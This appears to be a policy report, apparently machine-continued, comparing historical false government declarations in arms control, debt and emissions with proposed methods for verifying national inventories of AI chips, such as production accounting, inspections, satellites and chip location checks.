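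### What the United States and the European Union collect

The United States publishes no national compute figure. Private companies own most of its AI hardware and measure it in different ways. Outsiders can still estimate much of it from company accounts and chip sales. Epoch AI attributes more than 70% of the world's AI compute to five American companies, but that share is based on ownership and includes data centers in other countries.

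The US government briefly tried to collect more. In October 2023 President Joe Biden ordered companies to report any computing cluster capable of 10^20 operations a second for AI training (100 EFLOPS, or about 100,000 H100s at FP16) and any training run of more than 10^26 operations. The Commerce Department proposed a rule for regular reporting in 2024, but had not completed it when Donald Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The reports would have gone to the government, not the public, and would not have covered clusters below the threshold.

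The department also proposed in January 2024 that cloud companies verify who their foreign customers are. Zakaria wants a rule of this kind because he could not find out how much American compute Chinese companies rent. He asked the four major American cloud providers, and none would tell him.

The EU collects information about AI models and data centres. Under its AI Act, developers must notify the European Commission when they train a general-purpose model with more than 10^25 operations. These notifications show how much compute went into a model, but not how many chips the developer has.

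The EU's energy rules come closer to an inventory. Data centers with at least 500 kilowatts of computing equipment must report every year to a European database. Operators give each site's location, owner, power capacity, electricity use and a measure of server capacity, but not the number or type of AI chips. The EU publishes only national and EU-wide totals. Data centers that serve only defense or civil protection are exempt, so an inventory built from this database would omit purely military sites.

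## What the cases have in common and where they differ

Of the 17 declarations compared below, 13 were too low and one, China's growth figure, was probably too high. South Africa's uranium inventory held up when checked, Iraq's 2002 denial was nearly right, and national methane reports erred in both directions.

| Declaration | Declared | Later finding | Direction | Kind of error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
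| Soviet arms in Europe, 1990 | 71,645 items | About 5,500 wrongly exempt, perhaps 2,000 to 18,000 missing | Too low | Reclassification, omission |
| Soviet SS-23 missiles, 1988 | 239 | 72 more with allies | Too low | Reclassification |
| Soviet germ weapons, 1987 | None | Large program | Too low | Omission |
| Russian nerve agents, 1990s | No Novichok | Novichok attack in 2018 | Too low | Omission |
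| Syrian chemical weapons, 2013 | 1,300 tonnes | Another plant, bombs, rockets | Too low | Omission |
| Libyan mustard agent, 2004 | 25 tonnes | Over a tonne more, filled shells | Too low | Omission |
| Iraqi germ weapons, 1991 | None | Filled bombs and warheads | Too low | Omission |
| Iraqi weapons, 2002 | None | About 5,000 old munitions | Slightly low | Mostly accurate |
| North Korean plutonium, 1992 | 90 grams | More, perhaps up to 10 kilograms | Too low | False count, omission |
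| South African uranium, 1991 | Full inventory | Consistent | None | None |
| Greek deficit for 2008 | 5.0% of GDP | 9.4% | Too low | False counts, omissions, honest error |
| Argentine inflation, 2007–2011 | 8% a year | 20% | Too low | False count |
| Chinese growth, 2010–2016 | 11.5% a year before inflation adjustment | 0.5 to 2 points less | Probably too high | Inflated local reports |
| Chinese coal use, 2012 | 3.5 billion tonnes | 4.1 billion | Too low | Probably poor data |
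| Chinese CFC-11, from 2013 | No production | 7,000 extra tonnes emitted a year | Too low | Omission |
| Chinese HFC-23, 2023 | 902 tonnes | 5,600 from eastern China alone | Too low | Unexplained |
| World methane, 2023 | 326 million tonnes | 375 million | Mixed by country | Mostly poor measurement |

| Declaration | Who found the error, or cleared the figure | Method | Years | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
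| Soviet arms | US intelligence | Satellites, depot counts | 1, amount never settled | Delayed ratification, new pledges |
| SS-23 missiles | East Germany's defense ministry | Announcement | 2 | US finding of bad faith |
| Soviet germ weapons | Defectors, then Yeltsin | Testimony | 5 | Short-lived visits |
| Russian nerve agents | A Soviet chemist, then laboratories | Testimony, chemical analysis | About 20 | Russian denial |
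| Syrian weapons | OPCW | Samples, then open access | 13 | Loss of voting rights, 2021–2026 |
| Libyan mustard agent | New government | Access after a revolution | 8 | Destruction |
| Iraqi germ weapons | UNSCOM, helped by a defection | Production accounting, documents | 4 | Continued embargo |
| Iraqi weapons, 2002 | Iraq Survey Group | Search of the country | 2 | Invasion before the answer |
| North Korean plutonium | IAEA | Dating of samples | Under 1 | Nuclear crisis |
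| South African uranium | IAEA | Production accounting | 2 | Acceptance |
| Greek deficit | Eurostat, new statistics office | Access to accounts | Under 2 | Stronger audit powers |
| Argentine inflation | Economists, provinces | Separate price indexes | 6 | IMF censure |
| Chinese growth | Economists | Taxes, electricity, lights | Unsettled | Central control of provincial accounts |
| Chinese coal | China's statistics bureau | Economic census | About 3 | Higher emissions figures |
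| Chinese CFC-11 | Atmospheric scientists | Air measurements | 5 to 6 | Crackdown |
| Chinese HFC-23 | Atmospheric scientists | Air measurements | 5 from the start of the gap | No settlement |
| World methane | Harvard-led team | Satellite | 2 | None yet |

The years are approximate and run from the declaration to the point where public evidence settled whether it was right. Formal rulings would be a poor endpoint, because often nobody had the authority to make one. UNIDIR (2019) points out that the American–Soviet treaties created no independent organization to collect data and judge disputes. Each government decided for itself whether the other was complying.

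### Errors and incentives

Nearly all the errors benefited someone who handled the figures. States that had to disarm declared too few weapons, Greece declared too small a deficit, and Chinese provinces declared too much growth. But those who benefited were not always in the national government. Chinese makers of CFC-11 hid their production from the central government, and the Iraqi scientists who lied about dumping anthrax did so mainly because they feared Saddam.

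Most of the errors that don't favor the declaring country are in environmental inventories. Many governments appear to report more methane than their countries emit, and Canada and Russia understate how much carbon their land absorbs. An official who uses the wrong emission factor for cattle has no particular reason to err in the country's favor.

It is also easy to think of a motive once one knows the error. Research on government debt offers a fairer test, because it covers nearly every developing country and not just the ones that somebody caught. Countries that owe money to the World Bank must report all their foreign public debts to it. Horn, Mihalyi and colleagues (2024), in *Hidden Debt Revelations*, compared 51 editions of the resulting statistics, which cover 146 countries from 1970 to 2022. They measured hidden debt by how much each figure later changed:

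hidden debt = latest figure for a year − first figure for that year

Mozambique first reported $7.1 billion of debt for 2014, but the latest edition gives $8.5 billion. State companies had borrowed $1.2 billion with government guarantees that they did not disclose.

Upward revisions to yearly borrowing were four times as common as downward ones, and the average revision raised a country's debt by about 1% of GDP. If the mistakes were random, upward and downward revisions would roughly cancel out. Even the countries with the strongest institutions in the sample under-reported by about 0.5%.

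Underreporting debt fits the incentive, since lenders charge less when a country seems to owe less. But it could also result from weak bookkeeping, because an office that loses track of a state company's loan will leave it out, while offices rarely record a nonexistent loan by accident. Horn and colleagues stress that not all hidden debt was hidden deliberately. The direction of an error is therefore only modest evidence of dishonesty.

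Michalski and Stoltz (2013), in *Do Countries Falsify Economic Data Strategically?*, looked for motive by testing countries' records of payments to and from the rest of the world against Benford's law, the first-digit pattern that Greece's data fitted badly. The records failed the test in groups of countries that had fixed exchange rates, owed more abroad than they owned there, or were vulnerable to a sudden flight of capital. These countries would lose most by alarming investors, though the test cannot show in which direction any figures were changed.

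### What outsiders can check

Debt figures were more accurate when someone outside the government had a record to check them against. The World Bank knows what it has lent, and investors can look up a publicly traded bond. Horn and colleagues found only very small revisions to both kinds of debt. Revisions were largest for loans from other governments and from private lenders other than bondholders, whose contracts often include non-disclosure clauses.

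The same national offices reported all these debts, so differences in honesty between countries cannot easily explain the contrast. Martinez found a similar pattern in GDP, where autocracies exaggerated government spending and investment but not trade, which appears in other countries' customs records. In arms control, the main omissions were outside the places inspectors could visit.

However, some false or misleading figures were openly visible. The Soviet data books listed the divisions that the army had reassigned to the navy, and China's HFC-23 reports are far below what a station in South Korea detects. Both governments could argue about rules or sources, so outside measurements did not force them to concede.

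North Korea is a stranger exception, because it gave inspectors the plutonium that exposed its false declaration. It probably did not realize that they could tell when the plutonium had been separated. So the pattern depends on what a government believes outsiders can measure, and a new technique may surprise it once.

### Missing items and false counts

All eight false arms declarations left something out, although North Korea also gave a false account of material it showed to inspectors. Inspection probably explains part of this pattern. The US National Academies' *Monitoring Nuclear Weapons and Nuclear-Explosive Materials* (2005) judged that IAEA-style safeguards should detect any significant diversion from declared nuclear stocks. With undeclared stocks, the main problem was "knowing where to look". A government that expects inspectors at its listed sites will therefore prefer to cheat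 elsewhere.

Leaving out a known site would be harder. Existing nuclear weapon storage bunkers look distinctive in satellite photographs, as the National Academies noted, so an omitted one would be an obvious target for a challenge inspection.

Errors in economic statistics are often false entries rather than omissions. Argentina collected real prices but published a false inflation rate, and a Greek office understated the government's interest bill. Nobody checked those entries on the spot, so officials did not need to keep anything out of the accounts. HFC-23 declarations may be similar, since the plants are on the official list but some of them probably release more than they report.

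### Early suspicion and late proof

In Syria, the Soviet Union and Zambia, outsiders had doubts years before they were confirmed. Inspectors doubted Syria's declaration within a year but did not see the missing bombs for 13 years. American officials suspected a Soviet germ weapons accident in 1979, and Russia admitted the program in 1992. Investors openly questioned Zambia's debt figures in April 2018, and the country defaulted in 2020. In 2021, after months of comparing records with its creditors, it published higher figures, and its new president said the "hole is bigger than expected". The reported debt for 2021 has since risen from $12.5 billion to $15.7 billion.

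In a newer version of their study, which covers up to 187 countries over more than a century, Horn and colleagues found that nearly half of all sovereign defaults in the past hundred years coincided with large upward revisions to debt figures. They attribute the timing mainly to lenders and the IMF examining a country's books most closely when it is in trouble, and they found no evidence that governments timed the revelations for political gain. For debt, access to the records seems to matter more than the motives of whoever takes office. In Syria and Libya, that access came only with a change of government.

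Libya does not fit the first half of the pattern, because inspectors had raised no public doubts about its chemical weapons. Hansen (2011), in *Intelligence and Nuclear Proliferation*, lists Iraq in 1991 and Libya until 2004 among the nuclear proliferation cases whose seriousness surprised observers.

Measurements sometimes provided early proof without a defector or a revolution. IAEA laboratories showed within months that North Korea's declaration was false, and air samples showed that someone was making CFC-11. But neither method established the amount.

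### When the accusers were wrong

Three of the largest accusations went wrong in much the same way. American officials overestimated the arms missing from the 1990 Soviet declaration, Britain most likely overestimated the Soviet stock of nerve agent, and in 2003 the US government treated Iraq's unexplained anthrax as a stockpile.

In each case, analysts had an idea of what weapons had once existed or what factories could have made, but they knew too little about what had since happened to the weapons or how much the factories had produced. They counted much of what they could not explain as hidden.

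The consequences were very unequal. The error over Soviet tanks added to a dispute that delayed a treaty by some months, and the error over Iraq helped bring about a war. American intelligence has also erred the other way, which weakens the case for giving declarations the benefit of the doubt. Good Authority, a political science site, notes that it underestimated the ability of Pakistan and North Korea to build nuclear weapons. Overestimates can lead to needless confrontation, while underestimates can leave governments suddenly facing a nuclear-armed state.

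Outsiders can also correctly identify an inaccurate figure but mistake an error for a lie. China's coal figures were too low, but probably because of poor data, and the foreign analysts who estimated its emissions also made mistakes.

### Why the cases give no cheating rate

How often do governments make false declarations? Even a complete list of known cases would not answer this, because

known false declarations = all declarations × share that are false × share of the false ones that somebody detects

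Suppose outsiders have exposed 10 false declarations out of 200. If they detect 90% of false declarations, about 11 are false, or 6%. If they detect only 20%, 50 are false, or 25%. The record gives the number exposed but not the detection rate, so we can't use it alone to work out how many declarations were false.

Better inspection also makes the record look worse, since it exposes more violations. Peh and Park (2026), in *The Role of Detection in Nuclear Non-Proliferation Regime*, argue that critics are wrong to treat North Korea as proof that the Non-Proliferation Treaty failed, because inspectors exposed its violations. The same system missed Iraq's secret program before 1991, and a count of known violations would have made it look healthier during that time.

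Researchers add a further bias when they choose what to study. The National Institute for Public Policy's *Securing Compliance With Arms Control Agreements* (2018) used the same 12 questions to examine four cases, from German rearmament after the First World War to North Korea. All four were real or apparent violations, so they can show how governments respond to cheating but not how common it is. Accurate declarations get less attention. The Washington Times (2020) described nine failures in its report on an American review of Russia's arms control record. The one positive finding was that Russia was complying with New START, a treaty on long-range nuclear weapons.

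Official reviews of this kind are also a poor basis for a count because their authors are not neutral. The Federation of American Scientists criticized an American report that found the United States in full compliance with the INF Treaty throughout 2019. The finding seemed technically correct, but the United States and Russia had both suspended their obligations under the treaty that February.

Counting all the members of a treaty gives a better denominator. The Non-Proliferation Treaty has 191 parties, according to *The NPT Is Dead, Long Live the NPT!* from the German research institute SWP. Of the more than 20 states that have considered acquiring nuclear weapons since 1970, only India, Pakistan and North Korea have them today. That is encouraging about nuclear weapons but is little evidence of how accurate declarations are, since a state can give up the bomb and still misreport its uranium.

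States also choose which treaties to join. In *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?*, Von Stein (2005) re-examined Beth Simmons's earlier study of an IMF rule and asked whether states comply because a treaty binds them or because of the conditions that led them to sign. Simmons and Hopkins (2005) replied in *The Constraining Power of International Treaties* that both can be true, and that this selection accounted for little of the disagreement between the two studies. In a later review of the research, Simmons acknowledged that almost all studies of how treaties affect states face serious selection problems.

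Several datasets cover many states, but these do not measure whether declarations were accurate:

- Lippert (2025), in *Adversarial conventional arms control in Europe*, records whether European arms agreements since 1919 are still in force.
- Morrow and Jo score how far armies in 20th-century wars obeyed the laws of war on nine issues.
- Fuhrmann, in *Nuclear Latency Dataset*, lists 253 sensitive nuclear plants and marks those that states may have built in secret. It cannot include a plant that is still secret.

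A rate from one agreement might not apply to another. Kaplow (2013) observes that violations vary widely between international institutions, and over time within a single institution whose rules have not changed.

The debt study comes closest to giving a rate of underreporting. Governments had initially left out 12.6% of all lending by value, about $1 trillion. This is a minimum, because loans that nobody ever reveals do not show up as revisions, and the most recent figures have had less time to be revised. The median revision was only 0.09% of GDP, compared with a mean of 1.06%, so most reports were nearly right and a minority were badly wrong. The rate would not transfer easily to weapons, because every loan has a lender who wants to be repaid, and nobody outside the country has a similar claim on a hidden shell.

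### A total, a place or a motive

| Method | Total | Location | Intention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Air measurements | Emissions, with a margin of error | A region at best | No |
| Night lights | Growth, roughly | Broad areas | No |
| Production accounting | Yes, as a range | No | No |
| Satellite photographs | Only items in the open | Yes | Rarely |
| Samples from a site | Rarely | Only the sampled site | Rarely |
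| Inspection of listed sites | Yes, for those sites | No undeclared sites | Rarely |
| Accounts and archives | Yes | Often | Often |
| Defectors and officials | Roughly | Often | Often |
| Digit tests | No | No | No |

Methods that work from a distance are good at totals, but their results change as researchers improve them. Gibson, Olivia and Boe-Gibson warn in their review that satellites not designed for economic research can mislead economists, especially about changes over time and about small or rural areas. Chiovelli, Michalopoulos and colleagues (2025) tried to fix this in *Illuminating the Global South* by building a single series for 1992 to 2023 from two satellite systems. They corrected for bright places that had saturated the older sensors and for light that spilled into neighboring areas. In the low-income settings they tested, the corrected series predicted local development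 better than the raw one.

Photographs mainly show where things are, but they can also give some evidence of intention. The Los Angeles Times (1990) reported that American satellites had found many of the Soviet weapons east of the Urals rusting in the open. An army that planned to bring the weapons back soon would probably have looked after them better. The Pentagon reportedly thought the Soviets would need two years to rebuild a force that could threaten Western Europe.

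Showing that a false figure was a lie requires evidence that its author knew it was false. Greece's case is unusually clear because one division of the finance ministry had calculated the correct interest bill before another reported the wrong one. Digit tests can never provide such evidence. Aragão and Linsi (2022), in *Many shades of wrong*, complain that such statistical studies have shown that manipulation occurs but paid less attention to how officials do it, so they examined three scandals in depth, including Greece's.

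Where there are no such records, the timing of an error is the next best evidence, as with HFC-23 and autocracies' growth figures, but timing does not show what any particular official knew.

Defectors can describe orders and motives that no instrument can detect, but their numbers need checking. Experts doubted some of Alibekov's claims about Soviet germ weapons. Kamel's account of Iraq's weapons was largely correct, but inspectors had no way to confirm it.

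## How a declared compute inventory could be checked

Researchers have proposed many ways to check a declaration of AI compute, but no government appears to have tried them on another country's chips. Inspectors could use existing methods to check whether a list of chips is correct, mainly by visiting the listed sites and counting. Showing that the list is complete is much harder. The leading proposals track chips from the factories, since very few factories can make them. But the chips change hands several times after that, and smugglers have moved hundreds of thousands of them.

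### Four proposals

Baker and colleagues designed their system for states that would try hard to hide violations from each other. Organizations with thousands of AI chips would declare what they own and what they use it for. A verifier, which could be a rival government or an international body, would then check four things:

- Each declared use really took place.
- Each declared use followed the agreed rules.
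- The listed data centers had no large undeclared uses.
- No large group of chips is missing from the list.

A state that wanted to cheat would choose the weakest of these checks, so strengthening the other three would add little.

The proposal has six layers of verification. Three rely on people: whistleblower programs, interviews with staff, and national intelligence agencies. The other three are technical. Security features in the chips could record what the chips do, devices between the chips could sample the data they exchange, and sensors could measure things like power use. Each layer is meant to cover all four checks, so that one layer can catch what another misses.

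Baker and colleagues expect that states could get around the technical layers until researchers make much more progress. Most of the technical work also concerns how chips are used, which matters less for checking an inventory. The verifier could look for chips missing from the list by checking the location and owner of randomly chosen chips from manufacture to destruction.

Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, deal more directly with counting. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants governments to halt progress toward superhuman AI. In their simpler scheme, each country reports its data centers and chips, a registry records every change of owner or location, and inspectors count a random sample. Cameras then show whether any chips leave. In a more advanced scheme, the chips transmit their locations.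 To check that a declaration is complete, Scher and Thiergart would rather track chips from the factory than search for secret data centers, which they think are too easy to hide.

| Check | Time needed | What it mainly tests |
|---|---|---|
| Counting chips and reading their identity numbers | Under 1 year | Correctness |
| Satellite photographs | Under 1 year | Completeness, for large sites |
| Joint monitoring of what enters and leaves data centers | Under 2 years | Correctness between visits |
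| Location checks by signal timing | 2 to 4 years | Correctness, with some leads on missing chips |
| Seals and other evidence of tampering | 1 to 5 years | Correctness |

The times are Scher and Thiergart's estimates from 2024, and they assume that governments badly want an agreement.

The draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) goes furthest. The United States and China would lead a coalition that banned training runs above 10^24 operations and required approval for runs above 10^22. Nobody could keep more than 16 H100-equivalents together outside a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. At full speed, they would need about two years to perform 10^24 operations but only about a week to perform 10^22, so unmonitored clusters within the limit could still do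 some training that required approval.

This rule makes completeness easier to enforce in one way, because an unlisted cluster of 20 H100s would itself break the agreement and inspectors would not have to show what it had been used for. But they would have to find clusters small enough to fit in a single rack of servers. The coalition would look for them through mandatory reports, power data, challenge inspections, whistleblowers and intelligence agencies. Scher and colleagues concede that the political will for such a treaty does not yet exist.

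The most recent proposal is *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 24 November 2026), by a group of Chinese and Western researchers. They ask how broad goals can become concrete claims that others can check, and they divide the methods into oversight, proof, and checks built into infrastructure. Checking claims is better suited to testing whether a declaration is correct than whether it is complete, because a government makes no claims about a site it leaves out. The researchers say that the methods vary in maturity and that workable arrangements need more research, testing and contact with officials and industry. The paper shows that researchers from both countries can agree on a framework, though they can't commit their governments to it.

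### Factory and sales records

TSMC, a Taiwanese company, makes about 90% of the world's most advanced AI chips, according to the UN Scientific Advisory Board. Scher and Thiergart count fewer than 20 facilities that make leading AI chips. They suggest that these facilities register with an international verifier and admit inspectors, and that the makers of essential equipment, such as the machines that print the finest circuits, register too.

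Inspectors could then use production accounting, as they did in Iraq and South Africa:

expected stock = chips made + imports − exports − chips scrapped

missing chips = expected stock − declared stock

Suppose, with invented numbers, that inspectors use production records to estimate that a country should have 5 million chips, with a standard error of 3%, or 150,000 chips. If they want no more than a 5% chance of accusing an honest government, they should raise an alarm only when the declared total falls short of the estimate by more than 1.645 standard errors, about 247,000 chips.

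If exactly 247,000 chips were missing, errors in the records would push the measured gap below the alarm level half the time. To limit the chance of missing a real gap to 5% as well, the gap has to be another 1.645 standard errors larger:

smallest gap reliably detected = 3.29 × 150,000 ≈ 490,000 chips

President Biden's 2023 order required companies to report training runs above 10^26 operations. About 12,000 H100s could perform that many in 100 days at full speed. The 490,000 chips are about 40 times that number, enough for more than a dozen such runs at once even if real training ran at a third of full speed. Reaching the draft treaty's limit of 10^24 operations in 100 days would take only about 120 H100s at full speed.

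Even if better records reduced the standard error to 0.1%, the smallest gap that inspectors could reliably detect would be about 16,000 chips, still enough for a large training run. Comparing totals can therefore help catch a government that has hidden a large part of its stock, but it is nearly useless for finding a single hidden cluster.

A standard error of 3% is plausible for outsiders. In April 2026 Epoch AI found that it had failed to subtract Oracle's chips from its "Other" category, which had inflated its count by about 1 million H100-equivalents, or 5%. Inspectors with access to chipmakers' accounts would probably do better.

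Inspectors could do better still by tracking individual chips, since each can carry an identity number. They would ask where a particular chip that a factory shipped in March is now, rather than whether 5 million chips are present. The uncertainty would then be limited to the chips they could not trace.

Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips* describes an older method in which employees watched a production run, followed the crates to their destination and accounted for each one. This was expensive, and it is hard to repeat for millions of chips at every stage. A chip may pass through a server maker, a distributor and a reseller before it reaches the company that uses it.

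Comparing two countries' trade records can expose gaps in the record of where hardware went. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Epoch AI found this difference consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips. Mismatches can also arise from differences in how customs offices classify goods or record their origin, so the gap is a reason to investigate, not a measurement of smuggling.

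Some chips are hard to assign even when their location is known. *WHERE ARE THE CHIPS NOW?* (Crawford, 2026) cites a Reuters report that about 600,000 Nvidia H200 chips were in storage in Hong Kong in November 2026, awaiting shipment to mainland China. An H200 is about as fast as an H100. Counting the stored chips would add nearly a quarter to China's official total for September 2026. A declaration that covered only installed chips or only the mainland could leave them out without breaking any rule.

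Customs records do not cover chips that a country makes for itself, and its government may control the factory that keeps the accounts. Inspectors would need to enter Chinese factories to check the chips China makes for itself, and Chinese inspectors would presumably expect access to American factories.

### Smuggled chips

Since 2022 the United States has restricted exports of the most advanced AI chips to China. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) cites an estimate that smugglers may have brought over 450,000 of these chips into China in 2024 and 2025. That is enough for one or two of the largest AI supercomputers of early 2026, and close to the number of chips that could go missing in the accounting example.

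Estimates of smuggled AI compute vary widely because nobody has complete records of smuggling. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million H100-equivalents through 2025. The bottom of the range is based on indictments and investigative reporting, which together suggest a total of nearly 300,000. Anything higher depends on a guess about how much smuggling remains hidden. The total would be about 600,000 if investigators have uncovered half of all smuggling, or 3 million, well above Epoch AI's range, if they have uncovered a tenth.

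An earlier study shows how weak the evidence can be. Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist estimated that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips to China in 2024, according to a 2025 announcement by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. Part of their evidence was 132 listings for restricted chips on three Chinese online marketplaces. Where sellers gave their stock, the average was about 1,200 chips for whole-server listings and 400 for card listings. The listings implied a total of around 100,000 H100s, but CNAS called the data patchy and likely unreliable, and several sellers could have been advertising the same chips.

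The Chinese government may not know how many smuggled chips are in the country, though parts of it probably know about some of them. *Covert Compute* (Kondi, 2026), a report for the research group C4ADS, uses Chinese government records and trade and corporate data to trace restricted Nvidia chips to Chinese buyers, including universities. But an office compiling a national total would have to collect such records from many agencies, and companies that bought smuggled chips may not want to report them. An honest Chinese declaration could therefore be wrong by several hundred thousand chips.

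Exporters have this problem too. The United States does not know where all the chips sold by American companies are now, so it could not fully check another country's declaration against its own records.

### Inspecting the listed sites

Physical inspection is the most mature check. Inspectors could visit a listed data center, count the chips and read their identity numbers without looking at any AI model or code. Baker and colleagues consider chip ownership much less sensitive than what companies do with the chips.

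Inspectors would not have to visit every site. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a country lists 200 data centers and that 10 of the entries are false. Inspectors choose 40 sites at random. The chance that all 10 false entries escape is:

160/200 × 159/199 × 158/198 × … × 151/191 ≈ 10%

The inspectors have about a 90% chance of visiting at least one false site, and the same chance of catching the country if they always recognize a false entry. If they recognized false entries only half the time, their chance of catching it would fall to about two thirds.

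Sampling is less likely to catch a small number of false entries. If only two of the 200 were false, 40 visits would have a 36% chance of including at least one of them. To have a 90% chance of catching a single false entry, inspectors would have to visit 180 sites. One site can hold a large share of a country's compute, so inspectors should visit the biggest sites every time and choose randomly among the rest.

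Inspectors could also sample chips within a building. If a site lists 50,000 chips and 1% of them are missing, checking 300 randomly chosen identity numbers would reveal at least one missing chip about 95% of the time. For the same missing percentage, a larger site needs hardly any more checks, so huge data centers are much less of a burden to inspect than they might seem.

None of this says anything about a 201st site that the country left off its list.

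Chips can also move between visits. American and Soviet teams once watched the gates of each other's missile factories, and Scher and Thiergart suggest similar joint monitoring at data centers. Most data centers already have security cameras, but a foreign verifier would need its own cameras or a reason to trust the host's. Baker and colleagues also suggest that inspectors examine a building during construction, as the IAEA does, to check for hidden rooms.

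The main obstacle is access, because a government would have to admit foreign inspectors to buildings where companies keep their most valuable secrets. Nuclear inspectors work under escort, and similar rules could limit what chip inspectors saw, but a host could also use such rules to obstruct them.

### Satellites and electricity

A large data center is hard to hide from satellites because it needs a power supply and cooling equipment and takes many months to build. By Koopmanschap and Barten's rule of thumb, 50,000 H100-equivalents draw about 50 megawatts, and the 490,000 chips in the accounting example would draw about 490 megawatts, roughly half the output of a large nuclear reactor. Scher and Thiergart think searching for data centers may work for those with more than 50,000 chips.

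Below that size, it is much less reliable. The world has tens of thousands of data centers, and probably only a small fraction contain AI chips. Satellite photographs would probably not show which ones do, and might not distinguish a data center from other industrial buildings. Electricity records have a similar weakness because many things use power. In many countries, the government also controls the utilities that keep these records.

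Baker and colleagues treat satellite images only as a supplement, since a determined state could get around them. The images can still make a data center harder to hide, because a builder who has to disguise one needs more contractors and unusual equipment, and each extra person might talk.

Satellites and production accounting partly make up for each other's weaknesses. Accounting can detect a large number of missing chips wherever they are, and satellites can detect a large site even when the accounts balance. Neither is good at detecting a modest number of chips in ordinary-looking buildings.

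### Asking a chip where it is

A chip could help to verify its own location. A trusted server sends it a signal and measures how long the reply takes. Since nothing travels faster than light, a quick reply proves that the chip is nearby:

maximum distance = signal speed × round-trip time ÷ 2

Signals in optical fiber travel about 200 kilometers per millisecond. If a chip's reply reaches a server 4 milliseconds after the server sends a request, the chip is at most 400 kilometers away. Using several servers in different places can narrow the area. The reply has to carry a digital signature made with a secret key stored in the chip, because otherwise another computer could answer in the chip's place.

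Jacob Feldgoise and two colleagues at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) compared signal timing with satellite positioning, inspections by video and mail, and several other methods. Feldgoise told Tavenner that only signal timing and physical inspection met all four of their criteria, which were verifiability, accuracy, security and repeatability. Physical inspections did not find more diverted chips per dollar than signal timing in any of the more than 10 million scenarios they simulated.

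They studied enforcement of American export controls, which is easier than checking a rival government's declaration. A smuggler usually has to defeat the chip's security with limited money and time, whereas a state could put its best engineers on the problem. Existing security features have a mixed record. Baker and colleagues note that individual researchers with small budgets have broken leading companies' protections, and that Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities discovered in 2024 in its own versions of the relevant technologies and those of its competitor AMD. Scher and Thiergart doubt that the keys in current chips are safe from the most capable states. They expect better-protected chips to take at least two years to develop.

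They also describe a quicker option that would not require new AI chips. A small secure processor could sit beside each chip, in an enclosure that disables the chip if anyone tampers with it. Developing the devices might take one or two years, and producing and installing them another year. This could only help with chips that inspectors could locate.

Signal timing can locate a chip to within about 20 miles at best, according to a CSET estimate reported in Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). That can show whether a chip is in Malaysia or China, but not whether it is in the declared building or one across town. The method might not reliably show whether chips stored in Hong Kong had crossed the border, because much of Hong Kong is within 20 miles of the mainland city of Shenzhen. It also can't locate a chip in a crate, because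 the chip can't reply.

A chip that stops replying could be broken, switched off or in the wrong country. But if a factory's records list a chip and nobody can locate it, inspectors know which chip to investigate. Signal timing is therefore one of the few technical methods that could help check whether a declaration is complete, provided that factories record every chip.

Adoption has been slow. Nvidia's tracking software, Fleet Intelligence, covered 100,000 chips by late November 2026, according to Voltgrid News. That is about 0.5% of the 20.2 million frontier chips Epoch AI has counted. Nvidia had given no start date for its location checks on cloud companies outside the United States.

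The Chip Security Act, introduced in the US Congress in May 2025, would make such checks compulsory. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, said in November that Nvidia's private reaction had been "yeah, of course we can do this", according to Bot Mutiny's *Rep. Foster Says Nvidia Privately Told Him It Could Implement Chip Tracking* (2026), which summarizes an interview in MIT Technology Review. Nvidia did not respond to the magazine, and Foster said that the company had never put anything in writing. Both sides have an interest in whether the checks are considered feasible, since the industry would bear the cost and Foster wants the bill to pass.

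Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* raises a different objection, that a chip's location means little without context. A chip in Singapore might be serving local customers of an American company or training a model for an intermediary with ties to China. This is a serious problem for export controls, which aim to deny compute to particular users, but less serious for an inventory organized by territory, which only has to record that the chip is in Singapore.

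Some steps need less new technology. In *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, Avellar lists checks that the United States could introduce on exported chips in about a year. But a rival government would have less reason to trust these checks, because American companies and officials would run most of them.

### People who know

Defectors and insiders exposed several of the false arms declarations, and they would probably help expose undeclared chips too. A hidden data center needs people to build it, supply it with power, and install and repair the servers. The teams that develop leading models are also large. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4, and Google DeepMind listed 1,254 for Gemini.

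Baker and colleagues suggest letting employees see, in confidence, some of what their employer has declared. An engineer who knew that a building held 30,000 chips could then notice that the employer had declared only 20,000. Verifiers would meet staff regularly in person, so an employee who wanted to report something would not have to contact them first. Rewards and anonymous reporting might also help.

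Whistleblower programs could begin soon because they need no new hardware, but nobody knows how well they would work. A state could limit a secret project to a few people it had vetted and kept under watch. Whistleblowers would need protection from their own government, not just their employer. Russia prosecuted Vil Mirzayanov for revealing the Novichok program, and he was fortunate that it dropped the case.

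AI may weaken this check. If AI systems take over more of the engineering, fewer people will know about any one project. Data centers will probably still need construction and maintenance workers for some time, so programs aimed at those workers may stay useful longer than programs aimed at researchers.

National intelligence agencies can look for hidden sites without a country's consent, and the IAEA has often learned of nuclear violations from these agencies. Smaller countries would have to rely on larger ones for this intelligence. If an agreement included the United States and China, other members might reasonably expect each of the two to watch the other closely. But an agency may be unwilling to reveal its sources, and the American estimates of missing Soviet arms and Iraqi anthrax show how badly agencies can misjudge what they cannot see.

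### Are chips easier to count than weapons?

AI chips are in some respects easier to check than weapons. Dozens of countries can make artillery shells, but very few companies can make advanced AI chips, and those companies keep sales records for their own purposes. Chips also come in whole units that can carry unique numbers, unlike nerve agent or anthrax. A hidden shell can still work after 20 years in a bunker, but a chip has to run to be useful, and one that stays switched off loses most of its value as faster ones appear. A running chip uses electricity and needs people to maintain it.

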